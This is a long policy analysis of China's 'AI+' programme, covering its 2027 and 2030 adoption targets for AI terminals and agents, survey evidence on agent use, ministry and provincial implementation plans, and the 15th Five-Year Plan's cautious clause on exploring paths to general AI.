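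But using generative AI is a much looser test than using an agent. In CNNIC's survey, 76 percent of users said they had AI answer questions, and 32.5 percent used it for work summaries, minutes or slides. A commercial count from the data firm QuestMobile is also lower, at 499 million monthly users of AI-native apps in May 2026, according to TechNode (2026), a technology news site. QuestMobile counted plug-ins and the AI that device makers build into their products separately, so this figure leaves out some of the terminals that the State Council wants to spread. The average user opened these apps 92.7 times a month for a total of 183 minutes, or about two minutes each time. That is long enough to ask a question and read the answer, but a user could also give an agent an instruction in that time and leave it to work alone for an hour.

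For firms, the research organisation Shaqiu came closest to measuring what the State Council describes. It found that 17.3 percent of Chinese enterprises used agents in late 2024 and 40.3 percent did by the first half of 2026, as Xinhua reported. Another rise of the same size over the next 18 months would bring the share to about 63 percent at the end of 2027, short of the target. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG for the third quarter of 2026, which Economic Information Daily also cited, 81 percent of Chinese respondents had agents in their technology or IT departments. KPMG asked about a narrower kind of use and still got twice Shaqiu's figure, so the two probably surveyed very different firms.

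Neither survey shows how much work the agents do. The consultancy iResearch found that 83.7 percent of agents in Chinese companies gave only general assistance and 16.3 percent did specialised work (艾瑞网, *2026年中国企业级 AI Agent 发展洞察报告*, 2026). Xu Qi, who chairs a supply-chain company, told the financial news agency 财联社 that many firms had only bought accounts for a large model and tried simple question-and-answer tools (*企业级AI Agent进入深水区*, 2026). Xu had a reason to describe other firms as behind, because Xu's company had just released its own agent framework, but iResearch's figures fit the description.

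The highest official figure is for "key industries", where the overall penetration rate of AI has passed 80 percent, according to NDRC data in Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). Xinhua did not list the industries or explain what a firm or an industry must do to count. In CNNIC's report, just over 30 percent of manufacturers above the official size threshold used AI in June 2026, a much lower figure for a group that ought to overlap with the key industries.

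Both figures could be correct. If ten industries had 100 firms each, and 30 firms in each of nine industries used AI and none in the tenth did, AI would have reached 90 percent of the industries but only 27 percent of the firms. The NDRC may have calculated its figure differently. The figure also covers all AI, including older systems such as cameras that detect faulty parts, so it cannot show that China has already met the 2027 target for terminals and agents. At the November press conference, Wang instead gave a count of more than 56,000 smart factories (National Business Daily's *我国人工智能发展速度及应用规模全球领先* (2026)).

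Some researchers count the agents themselves. China had 4.95 million active agents in 2026 and could have 197 million by 2030, according to an industry assessment summarised in TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026). That would be growth of 151 percent a year, but still only one agent for every seven people. Nobody can convert this number into a penetration rate, because one agent may serve thousands of customers and one user may run dozens of agents. The telecoms company ZTE has more than 80 at a single base in Nanjing, and Zhang Qianchao, who sells custom baseball caps from Hangzhou, has about 80.

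The research firm IDC, in a white paper with the computer maker Lenovo, predicted that 70 percent of Chinese cities would deploy agents by 2027, according to 钛媒体's *IDC：2027年，中国部署AI智能体的城市将达70%*. The forecast has the same number and year as the State Council's target but measures something else. A city government with one agent in its complaints office might count toward the 70 percent, regardless of what its residents used.

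### What the targets imply about expected capability

The State Council's targets commit officials to spreading terminals and agents by set dates, but they don't specify how capable these must be. At most, they imply a minimum level of ability. Few firms would keep paying for agents that failed at most tasks, so a government that expects very wide adoption by 2030 presumably expects agents to be useful and affordable by then. Even this is uncertain under the "either" rule, since people could keep buying AI phones for their cameras.

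The targets set no upper limit on what the AI can do. The freight forwarder counts as one adopter however many of its ten clerks the agent could replace. If a Chinese laboratory built AGI in 2029, the adoption rate among firms that already had agents would not change. The targets would therefore look the same under the tool view and the transformative view.

The choice of penetration rates as the measure counts a little in favour of the tool view. Governments use these rates to track products such as phones and broadband, which spread until nearly everyone has them, and the State Council put agents in the same category as watches and cars. In its discussion of the CNNIC figures, 人民邮电报's *7亿用户之后* (2026) explains that, in diffusion theory, a technology that passes 50 percent has won over mainstream users, who buy it because it is practical and good value. Planners who think in these terms seem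 to have a consumer product in mind. But officials also choose measures they can collect and compare across provinces, and a count of users, however loose, is easier to obtain than a score for how close a country's models are to human ability.

Chongqing's plan weakens the objection further because it combines the national target of 90 percent adoption with research on a much more ambitious kind of AI. In it, the city government tells a local institute to work on general AI that can generalise across fields, learn and evolve by itself, and make decisions based on values. The plan sets no percentage target for this research.

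## How ministries, provinces and firms carry it out

The AI+ Opinion made the NDRC the coordinator but did not divide the work among the other ministries. Wang Ruomeng described the commission's approach at its November 2026 press conference, according to Yicai. The NDRC starts with "scenarios", Chinese officials' term for a particular job in a particular kind of workplace, such as checking a mine tunnel for gas. It puts dangerous, dirty and exhausting jobs first, including mining, work at height and disaster relief. For whole sectors, it supports pilot bases, which supply computing power, models and data for problems that many firms share. It also wants detailed plans for the key industries, and other ministries often write these.

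### The software plan

The State Council had told service firms to bring agents into software, among other fields. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which writes many of the sector plans, followed with an "AI + software" plan that it dated 2 September 2026 and published on 11 September. The main targets that MIIT set for 2028 are:

- AI coding tools and development platforms that reach 20,000 software firms above the official size threshold;
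- 100 projects to upgrade software firms with AI;
- 100 benchmark applications of agent software in key industries;
- at least five high-quality open-source projects.

By 2030, the ministry wants AI upgrades across all critical software and expects AI programming and agents to become new sources of growth, according to Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026).

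The first target is loose because MIIT did not define when a tool has reached a firm. A company with 500 programmers might count even if only one team uses a coding assistant. The upgrade projects are more demanding because they change how a firm develops its software, but there are only 100 of them for 20,000 firms.

MIIT encourages local governments to support these upgrades from existing funds, favouring firms with the best results on measures such as code quality and the return on development work. Beijing's economy and information technology bureau runs a scheme of this type. A firm must spend at least 5 million yuan and have the finished system running before it applies. The bureau then grades the product and pays up to 10 percent of the cost if the AI only assists the user, up to 15 percent if the product is partly intelligent, and up to 20 percent for anything more advanced, with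 a ceiling of 30 million yuan. The firm must therefore find at least 80 percent of the cost itself.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) also wants coding tools that can carry out whole projects on their own. A lab trying to build AGI would want the same tools to speed up its research, but in the guidance on upgrades, MIIT is interested in whether software firms write better code at lower cost.

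For agents, MIIT concentrates on reliability and on connecting them to firms' existing systems. It wants general agents for offices and homes, lighter ones for phones and other devices, specialist ones for particular industries, and factory agents that behave in ways engineers can verify. National Business Daily reported that at the plan's press conference, Zhu Min of the China Center for Information Industry Development said an agent's abilities come from a rich supply of "skills", ready-made packages that equip it for a particular job. The ministry wants libraries of skills and app stores for agents. An AI that could learn any job by itself would have less need for ready-made skills.

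Wang Weiwei, a deputy director of MIIT's information technology department, said at the same press conference that software was changing from a tool that passively follows instructions into an "intelligent partner" that understands what users want and completes tasks alone. That is more than people usually mean by a tool, but it still fits the view of AI as a tool as long as firms choose the software's tasks and engineers can check its work, as the ministry asks in factories.

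### Manufacturing, energy and education

Of the other plans, the one for manufacturing is the most detailed. The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), from MIIT and seven other bodies, cover every step from design to after-sales service, and two appendices give guidance for individual industries and for firms. A separate MIIT plan, summarised in Xinhua's *China unveils plan to deepen integration of industrial internet, AI* (2026), deals with the networks that connect factory machines. The National Energy Administration's targets appear in a translation by CSET (2025).

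| Plan | Deadline | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2027 | 3 to 5 general-purpose large models in deep use; 1,000 industrial agents; 100 datasets; 500 scenarios; 1,000 benchmark firms |
| Energy | 2027 | At least 5 specialised large models; at least 10 demonstration projects; 100 scenarios |
| Industrial internet | 2028 | Network upgrades at 50,000 or more firms; datasets in 20 industries |

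Most of these numbers are counts of examples for other firms to copy. *Beijing's special action to promote 'Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing'* describes the method as "benchmark-and-replicate", in which officials validate a use of AI in a leading firm, then encourage its suppliers and customers to adopt it cheaply. State firms such as Baosteel and industry leaders such as the battery maker CATL have dominated adoption so far. They mostly use AI for single tasks such as visual inspection, which is much easier than having it run a whole production process.

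In November 2025 the National Energy Administration invited provincial governments and state firms to submit high-value scenarios for using AI, according to Dialogue Earth's *China seeks scalable AI models for its power sector*. Shortlisted projects could receive state funding and may later help shape industry standards. This gives power companies a reason to propose uses that already work on their own grids and that other companies could copy.

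CSET's *“AI + Education” Action Plan*, by contrast, sets overall goals for 2030 without numbers. Education officials want AI teaching at every stage of schooling, AI literacy for the whole population, and "systemic transformation" in teaching, research and school management. The uses include deciding where to build schools, monitoring classrooms and giving researchers agents. Officials who want every child to study AI presumably expect it to matter for decades, but such an education would be useful whether AI stays a tool or becomes much more.

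The manufacturing plan also includes a little frontier research. MIIT wants key laboratories to explore brain-inspired AI and "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. At a briefing in August 2026, vice-minister Xin Guobin again promised work on both, according to the state broadcaster's website. MIIT set no numerical target for this research, so local officials have less to gain from it than from a demonstration factory.

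### How provinces compete

Provincial governments sometimes publish plans before the central government does. Shanghai issued its "AI+ manufacturing" plan on 11 August 2025, ten days before the date on the AI+ Opinion. *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案* (2025), from the city's economy and IT commission and two other agencies, sets three-year targets of 3,000 manufacturers using AI, 10 benchmark models, 100 products, 100 scenarios and about 10 demonstration factories. Jiangsu had a three-year plan for AI in industrial software by 28 August 2026, five days before the date on MIIT's software plan, according to the Jiangsu government's *Action Plan for Developing “AI+” Industrial Software in Jiangsu Issued* (2026). Officials in both places may have seen national drafts, or may simply have known what was coming.

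Local officials have career and financial reasons to move quickly. They win promotion through visible achievements in fields Beijing has marked as important, according to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay in the US policy journal American Affairs. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan requires provinces to contribute their own money. Many cities also issue computing vouchers, which typically pay 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power to train models. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million.

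Hangzhou's other rewards show its priorities more clearly. The city pays 1 million yuan to a company that makes its model open source and 5 million yuan for a product that manufacturers or heavy industry can use, so companies that want public money have a strong reason to build for factories.

Competition also produces waste. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. A year later, Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, still found provincial governments financing rival AI companies in the hope of producing the next DeepSeek, sometimes backing firms based in other provinces. Lin argues that market forces drive China's AI rise as much as state direction does. Competition also limits what can be inferred about the leadership from local spending, since a city may back an AGI laboratory because its neighbour has one.

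### Pilot bases, standards and suppliers

China has more than 30 national pilot bases for AI applications, according to Xinhua. In Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software. The company plans to demonstrate 20 scenarios in product design, production control and business management, and to turn the results into a template that others can copy.

The bases are at an early stage and already have problems. In *抓好AI应用中试基地建设*, a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, 徐 and 潘 (2026) complain that the bases' functions overlap, that their management is incomplete and that it is unclear how they will make money. They attribute these problems to weak links with industry and its needs. They advise regions with little industry to use a neighbour's base rather than build a full set of facilities. Their criticism carries some weight because they support the programme.

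Standards are meant to let other firms reuse a solution that one firm has developed. MIIT said in August 2026 that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, according to the state broadcaster's website. Some are very narrow, such as the three that the market regulator issued for the steel industry, which cover datasets and the maturity of large models, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). Such standards let a steelmaker compare two suppliers' models without running its own trials. Officials have also issued opinions on the standardised use of AI agents, and Sinocism has published them in English.

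Small firms need help installing AI. On 31 August 2026, MIIT called for a national pool of 3,000 AI service providers by the end of 2027, with at least 100 in each province that hosts a national pilot zone for AI applications. *China launches special action to cultivate AI application service providers* (Chu, 2026) reports that the ministry wants these providers to package solutions to common business problems as small, standard products. A freight forwarder that needs an AI agent for its customs forms, for example, could then choose one from a local list.

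The forwarder may still hesitate because the agent might not work. MIIT therefore wants local governments to try rewards for first-time buyers and "risk compensation", which would use public money to cover part of a buyer's loss. These measures could persuade a cautious firm to try the agent, but they wouldn't help much if it kept failing.

### The ZTE base in Nanjing

ZTE's Nanjing base, which has more than 80 agents, is an example of a finished scenario. Its warehouse has over 100,000 storage locations, Xinhua reported in November 2026. Several agents together decide which box goes to which point on the production line, and when. After the factory closes each night, another agent reads the next day's orders, works out which materials the lines will need most, and has vehicles move them closer.

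ZTE says the distance travelled each month to collect materials fell from more than 400,000 metres to about 160,000, a cut of at least 60 percent. The saving is modest in absolute terms, at about 8 kilometres a day. The larger benefit may be that materials reach the line sooner, but the company gave no figure for that.

The cost is also unclear. ZTE's supply-chain operations at the base use more than 9 billion tokens (the small units of text that language models process) a day. If a million tokens cost 1 yuan, the daily bill would be more than 9,000 yuan. The tokens serve many agents besides the one that rearranges the warehouse, so a fair comparison of costs and savings would have to include the savings from all of them. It would also have to separate the agents' effect from that of the shuttle vehicles, the cranes and ordinary scheduling software, which warehouses used long before large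 models.

### Singer's objection

Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicted in September 2025 that the programme would fall short. He argued that AI, unlike the apps of the Internet+ years, needs further development in each workplace before it is reliable. A hospital, for example, may need months or years to adapt it to medical routines, regulations and existing computer systems.

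AI+ projects need funding during those years, but venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly 50 percent year on year in early 2025, and funding in the second quarter was only $4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade. Singer blamed slow growth, geopolitical tension and investors' fear of political controls. He did not expect the state to fill the gap, because growth was slowing and local governments had heavy debts. He concluded that most AI+ projects would stall before they solved the practical problems.

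AI companies did receive some money. Zhipu and MiniMax, two developers of large models, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which gave them access to public investors. Despite their debt, provincial governments were still financing AI companies that summer, Lin reported. According to Chu, a research institute under MIIT estimated the industry's size in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, up 40 percent from the year before.

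None of this fully answers Singer. Two listings do not show that venture funding as a whole recovered, and money for a model developer does not pay for a hospital to rebuild its records system. The national AI fund is also small for the task. Its 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion, equals roughly five months of funding at the depressed mid-2025 rate.

Cheaper models reduce only part of what an agent costs a firm. Lin notes that DeepSeek announced in May 2026 that it would permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent. If running the model makes up a fifth of the agent's cost, that cut lowers the total by only 15 percent. The cost of adapting the agent stays the same, and price wars leave suppliers with less profit to spend on that work.

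Adoption has gone better than Singer's argument suggests. The share of Chinese firms using agents more than doubled between late 2024 and the first half of 2026, and some adaptation has been quick. At the dairy company Mengniu, an employee with no programming background built a tool that helps diagnose sick cattle, using a Tencent platform, veterinary literature and his own experience on farms. Mengniu told Xinhua that assessing a case at a farm now takes two hours instead of about a day and a half. This shows that not every workplace needs years of investment, though it does not refute Singer's example, because a hospital faces stricter rules than a dairy farm.

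Singer's case is strongest on returns. In KPMG's global technology survey for 2026, which Xinhua cited, 88 percent of organisations were building agents into their systems, but only 24 percent reported a return on investment across several uses of AI. The other 76 percent may include firms that earned a return on a single use. The survey was also global, so it cannot show that Chinese firms do worse than others.

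Zhong Xinlong, who works at the same institute as Zhu, told Xinhua that agents are still not reliable enough at long tasks, which keeps many firms from using them in core operations. Even an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, if it never catches its own mistakes, will finish a 20-step task correctly only about 82 percent of the time and a 100-step task about 37 percent. A clerk can check a short customs form, but checking a hundred steps could take as long as doing the work. Zhong also named data leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents as reasons for caution.

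By late 2026, Singer looked too pessimistic about whether firms would adopt AI but more accurate about whether it would pay. His objection also assumes that AI will keep needing expensive adaptation. Better models could weaken that objection by making fewer errors and learning a workplace's routines on their own.

### What officials ask for

Chinese officials seem to share Singer's assumption. Pilot bases, service providers, skill libraries and steel standards are all ways to reduce the cost of fitting AI to a workplace. An AI that matched people at most cognitive tasks could learn much of a job as a new employee does, so it would need less of this help. It would still need access to data, permission to act and machines it could control, so some of the work would be worthwhile either way. But the effort going into adaptation suggests that officials expect AI to remain fairly specialised and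 imperfect at least until their 2027 and 2028 deadlines.

The top of the government has the same emphasis. On 16 October 2026 Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council executive meeting that heard a report on AI+'s progress. The State Council called AI a "key variable" for future development, which Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) translates as a "key factor". It wanted practical applications to drive technological innovation, and asked for more pilot testing, more scenarios and a better match between supply and industry's needs. A week earlier, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council had jointly published an opinion on new quality productive forces that calls for pilot bases and "high-value" scenarios. The State Council issued the AI+ Opinion alone, so the Party centre has now endorsed this way of delivering the programme in its own name.

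This is better evidence for the tool view than the adoption targets, because it concerns what officials reward. A provincial official gains more from a factory that cuts its costs than from a laboratory that might produce AGI in ten years. But MIIT and the energy regulator exist to improve industries, and they would probably ask for application scenarios and savings whatever the leadership privately expected from AI.

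Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT expert committee, told National Business Daily after the State Council's October meeting that China should put applications first and not throw itself into pure theory or a race for bigger models. The official account of the meeting contains no such warning. The State Council first asked for stronger research on core technologies and for new algorithms, then turned to applications.

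## The 15th Five-Year Plan and its clause on general AI

The Party's Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan are a better guide to the leadership's views than plans from MIIT or the energy regulator. Ministries expanded the Recommendations into the Outline, which contains a clause on general AI that the Party's passages on AI lack.

### AI in the Recommendations

*Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) covers AI+ in a single paragraph of section 14, on the Digital China Initiative, a programme to digitise the economy and government. The Central Committee wants AI to change how scientists do research. It also tells officials to "apply AI tools" in industry, culture, public wellbeing and social governance, and to "strive to gain the edge in AI industrial application".

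The word "tools", which looks like direct support for the tool view, probably came from the translators. Planners carried the passage over into the Outline almost unchanged. In the Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), they ask officials to "combine" AI with these fields and use no word for "tool". They also use a more aggressive phrase than "gain the edge", calling for China to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI application.

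The other passages on technology in the Central Committee's Recommendations are just as practical. Section 8 lists embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot) among six examples of future industries. Section 11 lists fields that deserve "unconventional measures", including chips and basic software, but not AI models. None of these passages mentions general AI. AI Safety in China calls the Outline the first major national policy document to use the term since 2023, which implies that the Recommendations do not use it.

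Xi did not mention AI when he explained the Recommendations to the Central Committee. He discussed seven issues, including growth, security and common prosperity, and his only related reference was to the Digital China Initiative. He also warned officials against "rushing headlong into new initiatives" in the name of new quality productive forces. He did not discuss chips or quantum computing either, though both are obvious priorities of the plan, so the omission of AI is only weak evidence that he did not expect it to transform society by 2030.

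### Computing power, models and data

The Outline covers AI at far greater length, mostly in Part Four, on Digital China. This part is available in English in the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* from EUCLERA, an EU-funded project on Chinese legal reform. It opens with the AI+ Opinion's promise of a revolutionary leap in productivity, then has one chapter each on what AI needs, its uses and its regulation.

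Computing power comes first. The planners want data centres concentrated in national hubs, close to green electricity, with one national system to monitor and allocate their capacity. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, explains in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert responses, that China needs to get more work from the chips it has because of American export controls. A national network could help by sending jobs to data centres that would otherwise stand idle. The planners also want more use of public cloud services, because many Chinese firms and agencies still run small data centres of their own. Schaefer cites a cloud utilisation rate of about 28 percent in China, against roughly 60 percent in the United States.

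The State Council asked for "ultra-large-scale" clusters in the AI+ Opinion. The planners are more cautious in the Outline, where they promise only to examine the case for them (*lunzheng*, 论证), which EUCLERA translates as "feasibility studies". They use the same verb for an international research station on the Moon. Chinese companies may still build very large clusters with their own money, but the plan does not commit the state to building them by any date.

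Buyers will also have reasons to choose Chinese hardware. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, writes in the DigiChina collection that the Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when agencies compare bids. If a Chinese supplier asked 110 yuan and a foreign one asked 100, the agency would treat the Chinese bid as 88 yuan and choose it. Sun reports that the model developer Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because public contracts increasingly depended on such compatibility.

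The planners repeat the AI+ Opinion's requests for work on model theory, architectures, efficiency and evaluation. They also want general-purpose large models and specialised industry models to develop together, with "high-value scenarios" driving improvements. Chapter 10 gives companies that lead state research projects more freedom to choose their technical route, so the state would not necessarily decide the best approach to AI.

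The data section, the most administrative, requires officials to draw up a single national inventory of data resources, build collections of text for training AI, and assemble high-quality datasets for energy, transport, manufacturing, education, health and finance. They must also work out rules for the reasonable use of training data. A laboratory building AGI would also want more text, but datasets sorted by industry are most useful to someone making a model for a power grid or a hospital.

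### AI+ and its six actions

The chapter on uses closely follows the AI+ Opinion, and AI Safety in China notes that many phrases are nearly identical. A box has one action for each of the Opinion's six fields. Some of the tasks are quite specific:

- In energy, AI should help control power grids and forecast the output of wind and solar plants.
- For consumers, officials should set up "AI experience centres" where people can try new products.
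- In the labour market, robots with embodied AI should take jobs that are dangerous or short of workers.
- Abroad, China should promote a World AI Cooperation Organisation and an international centre for AI applications.

Government departments may use large models too, but the planners want them to do so in a "safe, prudent, and orderly" way, a condition they don't set for factories or farms.

The targets of 70 and 90 percent adoption appear neither in this chapter nor among the plan's main indicators. Including them in the Outline, which other government plans must follow, would have given them more force. Their omission fits the view of Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, who describes the targets in *China's next five-year bet on AI* as aspirations that show officials and firms where to direct their efforts.

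The planners promise better AI laws, stronger registration of algorithms, security assessments and a system for managing risks over AI's life cycle. They also want rules on who owns what AI produces and who is liable for it. In chapter 5, on new industries, they propose two ways to regulate technologies that existing law does not fit. "Sandbox regulation" lets companies try a product, such as a driverless taxi, within set limits while officials work out the rules. Under "trigger-based regulation", companies go ahead and officials step in when a concrete problem appears. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in the DigiChina collection that both approaches show China using law to speed up innovation.

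### Future industries and core technologies

In chapter 5, the planners list embodied AI as a future industry, alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. General AI is not on the list. The listed industries are to get more funding and a way of sharing investors' risks. In a box on new industries, the planners put embodied AI second, after chips. They call for training grounds for robots, joint training in virtual and physical settings, and models that combine a "large brain" with a "small brain", Chinese roboticists' terms for the software that plans a task and the software that controls movement.

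Chapter 8, on core technologies, separates AI from chips. The planners promise "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" for chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields where China depends on foreign suppliers. The next section, on strategic frontiers, lists AI first, followed by quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. The planners seem to regard chips as an urgent problem and AI as an opportunity, although better chips would also help Chinese companies train stronger models.

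The box of frontier research in the same chapter has an entry on AI that covers high-performance chips, new model architectures, explainable and decision-making algorithms, and safety technology. That entry does not mention general AI, but four entries later, under brain science, the planners call for scientists to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" (构建类脑通用智能系统).

This second reference to general intelligence is worded more firmly than the clause in Part Four, since building something is a bigger commitment than exploring it. It also appears in a list of research tasks, which may give scientists a better claim to funding. But it comes at the end of an entry mainly about how the brain works and how to treat its diseases. "Brain-inspired" research imitates features of biological brains, such as neurons that send brief pulses of current, and is separate from work on the large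 language models behind most of today's AI products. The entry gives no test for whether a system is general. Brain-inspired intelligence was already a goal of the 2017 plan, so this item may continue an older programme.

### The indicators

None of the Outline's 20 main indicators measures AI directly. The most relevant ones are:

| Indicator | 2025 level | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Core digital industries' share of GDP | 10.5% (2024 figure) | 12.5% in 2030 |
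| Annual growth in R&D spending | 9.1% | Above 7% |
| High-value invention patents per 10,000 people | 16 | Above 22 in 2030 |
| Annual growth in labour productivity | 6.1% | Above GDP growth |

All four are "anticipatory", meaning the government expects these results but does not bind itself to them. It reserves binding targets for areas such as carbon emissions and grain.

Core digital industries include telecommunications, cloud computing and chips as well as AI. If the economy grows by 4.5 percent a year, these industries would have to grow by about 7.6 percent a year from 2024 to reach their target share for 2030. That is healthy growth for a technology sector, but much slower than one would expect if machines were about to take over most intellectual work.

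However, the indicator is a flawed measure of AI's effect. When a steel mill uses AI to make better steel, the gain counts as steel output, which raises GDP and so lowers the digital industries' share of it. Large gains from AI+ in factories, farms and hospitals would therefore make the 12.5 percent goal harder to reach.

AI Safety in China reports that Zheng Shanjie, who heads the NDRC, cited a projection of more than 10 trillion yuan in output from AI-related industries by 2030 at a press conference in March 2026. The 2017 plan had the same figure for 2030. Officials may have changed what they count, but the public projection has apparently not risen since 2017, before large language models became popular.

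### Changes since the 14th plan

AI had a small part in the 14th Five-Year Plan, which covered 2021 to 2025. In the DigiChina collection, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts six mentions of AI in that plan and 52 in the new one. AI Safety in China counts 30 in the new plan, presumably by a different rule, but either figure is far above six.

According to AI Safety in China, the 14th plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier science, whereas the new one is about using it productively. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute goes further in the DigiChina collection, calling AI "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation".

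This change is weak evidence for the tool view. Planners once listed AI with other research topics and now want it in every sector, but the 14th plan came before ChatGPT, when far fewer AI products were ready for ordinary firms to adopt. Any government updating its plans in 2026 would have written more about adoption. The planners also kept AI at the head of the strategic frontiers and added a clause on general AI, so their interest in research did not shrink as their focus on applications grew.

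### Twelve characters

The clause is in chapter 12's section on models. The planners first encourage innovation in multimodal AI (which handles text, images and sound together), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence (in which many agents or machines work on a problem jointly). In the same sentence, they then add twelve characters, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general AI".

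*Tansuo* (探索), "explore", is a mild verb that suits something officials want to try before they commit themselves. Elsewhere in the Outline, the planners use it for giving schoolchildren spring and autumn holidays and for new ways of paying research grants. They use a stronger phrase, "accelerate breakthroughs", for basic theory and core technologies at the start of the paragraph that contains the general AI clause.

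EUCLERA translates the clause as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the Chinese has no "actively". The planners wrote "actively explore" (积极探索) in the next chapter, about using digital technology to improve local clinics and make education fairer, and there EUCLERA leaves out "actively". A reader who relied on the English would think the planners were more eager about general AI than about these uses of digital technology, when their wording suggests the reverse.

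"Development paths" (发展路径) is vague in two ways. Chinese nouns do not usually mark the plural, so the planners may have had one path in mind or several. The phrase also has no equivalent of "towards", so it could mean technical routes to an AI that does not exist yet, or ways for China to develop general AI as a field. The planners do not claim to know how to do either.

The clause on general AI comes just after agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, so a reader could take these as candidate routes to it. AI Safety in China concludes from this part of the plan that Beijing is not betting only on ever larger models. The grammar doesn't settle whether the three are meant as routes, because the comma may simply separate two tasks.

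The planners attached no date, budget or responsible agency to the clause, but this is weak evidence of how they regard general AI, because most research tasks in the Outline lack them too. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, describes the plan in the DigiChina collection as "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Nuclear fusion is a fairer comparison, since it is also a distant and uncertain technology. For fusion, the planners list experiments with burning deuterium-tritium plasma, work on fuel, lasers and magnets, and feasibility tests of several technical routes. A physicist could tell in 2030 whether the experiments had taken place, whereas almost any research on general AI, however minor, would satisfy the clause in Part Four.

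### Who added the clause?

The clause entered the plan after the Central Committee adopted its Recommendations on 23 October 2025 and before the government submitted a draft Outline on 5 March 2026. It appears in NPC Observer's *15th Five Year Plan Draft NON FINAL* (2026) with the same wording as in the final text. Other sentences changed during the legislature's session. For example, "mobile payments" became "digital payments" in Part Four, and the chapter on research gained a phrase about tolerating failure.

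The clause most likely came from an official or adviser in one of the ministries that wrote the Outline. Senior leaders could have removed it and did not, so they were evidently willing to have general AI in the plan. But if they had wanted to ask for it themselves, they would probably have done so in the Recommendations.

### "General-purpose AI" or AGI?

English versions of the clause differ. Xinhua, the official news agency, uses "artificial general intelligence", the term American laboratories use, in its report on the draft, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). EUCLERA uses "general AI". Johanna Costigan, an independent writer who helped edit the DigiChina collection, prefers "general-purpose AI" because she thinks *tongyong* (通用) describes how widely people can use a system, not how closely it resembles a human mind.

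The rest of the Outline partly supports Costigan. In the sentence after the clause, the planners pair *tongyong* large models with models "specialised" (专用) for an industry, and in the box on frontier research, *tongyong* quantum computers with specialised ones. In both cases the word refers to the range of tasks a machine can do, not to whether it does them as well as a person.

The plan's call to explore paths to "general-purpose AI" must refer to something more general than the models of early 2026, because the planners treat today's general-purpose models as existing products, to be developed alongside industry models and used in high-value scenarios. A system that could do nearly every cognitive task well would count as AGI even if the translation calls it "general-purpose AI". The most defensible reading is that the planners want researchers to look for a more general kind of AI but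 have not specified how capable it should be.

Xinhua's wording is some evidence for the stronger reading, since it is a state agency and could have avoided a loaded American term. But its translators may have used the standard dictionary equivalent without thinking about American laboratories.

### Earlier official uses

Chinese officials had used the phrase before. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Political Bureau told officials to attach importance to the development of general AI, according to the official readout of its meeting. "Attach importance to" is a stronger instruction than "explore", and the Political Bureau outranks the ministries that wrote the Outline. In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI, including exploring "new paths" to it.

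The Beijing wording is so close to the Outline's that national planners may have borrowed it, or both documents may have used a phrase already common among officials and scientists. Either way, the clause looks less like a new forecast from 2026. The Beijing wording also shows that research on general AI had local government support almost three years before the national plan mentioned it.

These precedents make it hard to argue that the leadership's interest in AGI rose steadily. The Political Bureau named general AI in 2023, the State Council left it out of the AI+ Opinion in August 2025, the Central Committee left it out of its AI passages that October, and ministries put it into the Outline by the following March. The documents' different subjects may explain much of this pattern, since the Outline has to cover research as well as adoption.

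### First reactions

Trivium China's briefing of 6 March 2026, *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda*, calls the plan "the first consequential national policy document" to mention AGI. It connects the mention to an argument in Washington over Beijing's intentions, in which the race to AGI has become a driving force of American technology policy. The description is compatible with the Political Bureau's mention of AGI in 2023, because that appeared in a meeting summary, not a policy document.

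AI Safety in China, published by the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls the plan's reference to general AI notable but "deliberately cautious". In its view, "exploring pathways" implies neither an early date nor confidence in any one approach, and the clause's brevity suggests that Beijing is still concentrating on nearer-term applications.

Costigan compares the draft Outline with the premier's work report, which appeared on the same day, sets priorities for 2026 alone and does not mention AGI. She infers that the planners see AGI as a longer-term goal, worth some researchers' time but not urgent enough for a one-year programme. The work report is much shorter than the Outline, so it leaves out many research topics, but it does mention agents and open-source models.

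Costigan also thinks the clause sets out what companies may do. In her view, Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, can say publicly that he wants to create AGI, but the government does not want the whole industry to pursue it. This interpretation goes further than the text, which does not limit what companies may pursue. She also calls the clause "as close to a mention of AGI as the FYP gets", but this overlooks the brain-inspired general intelligence system in the box on frontier research.

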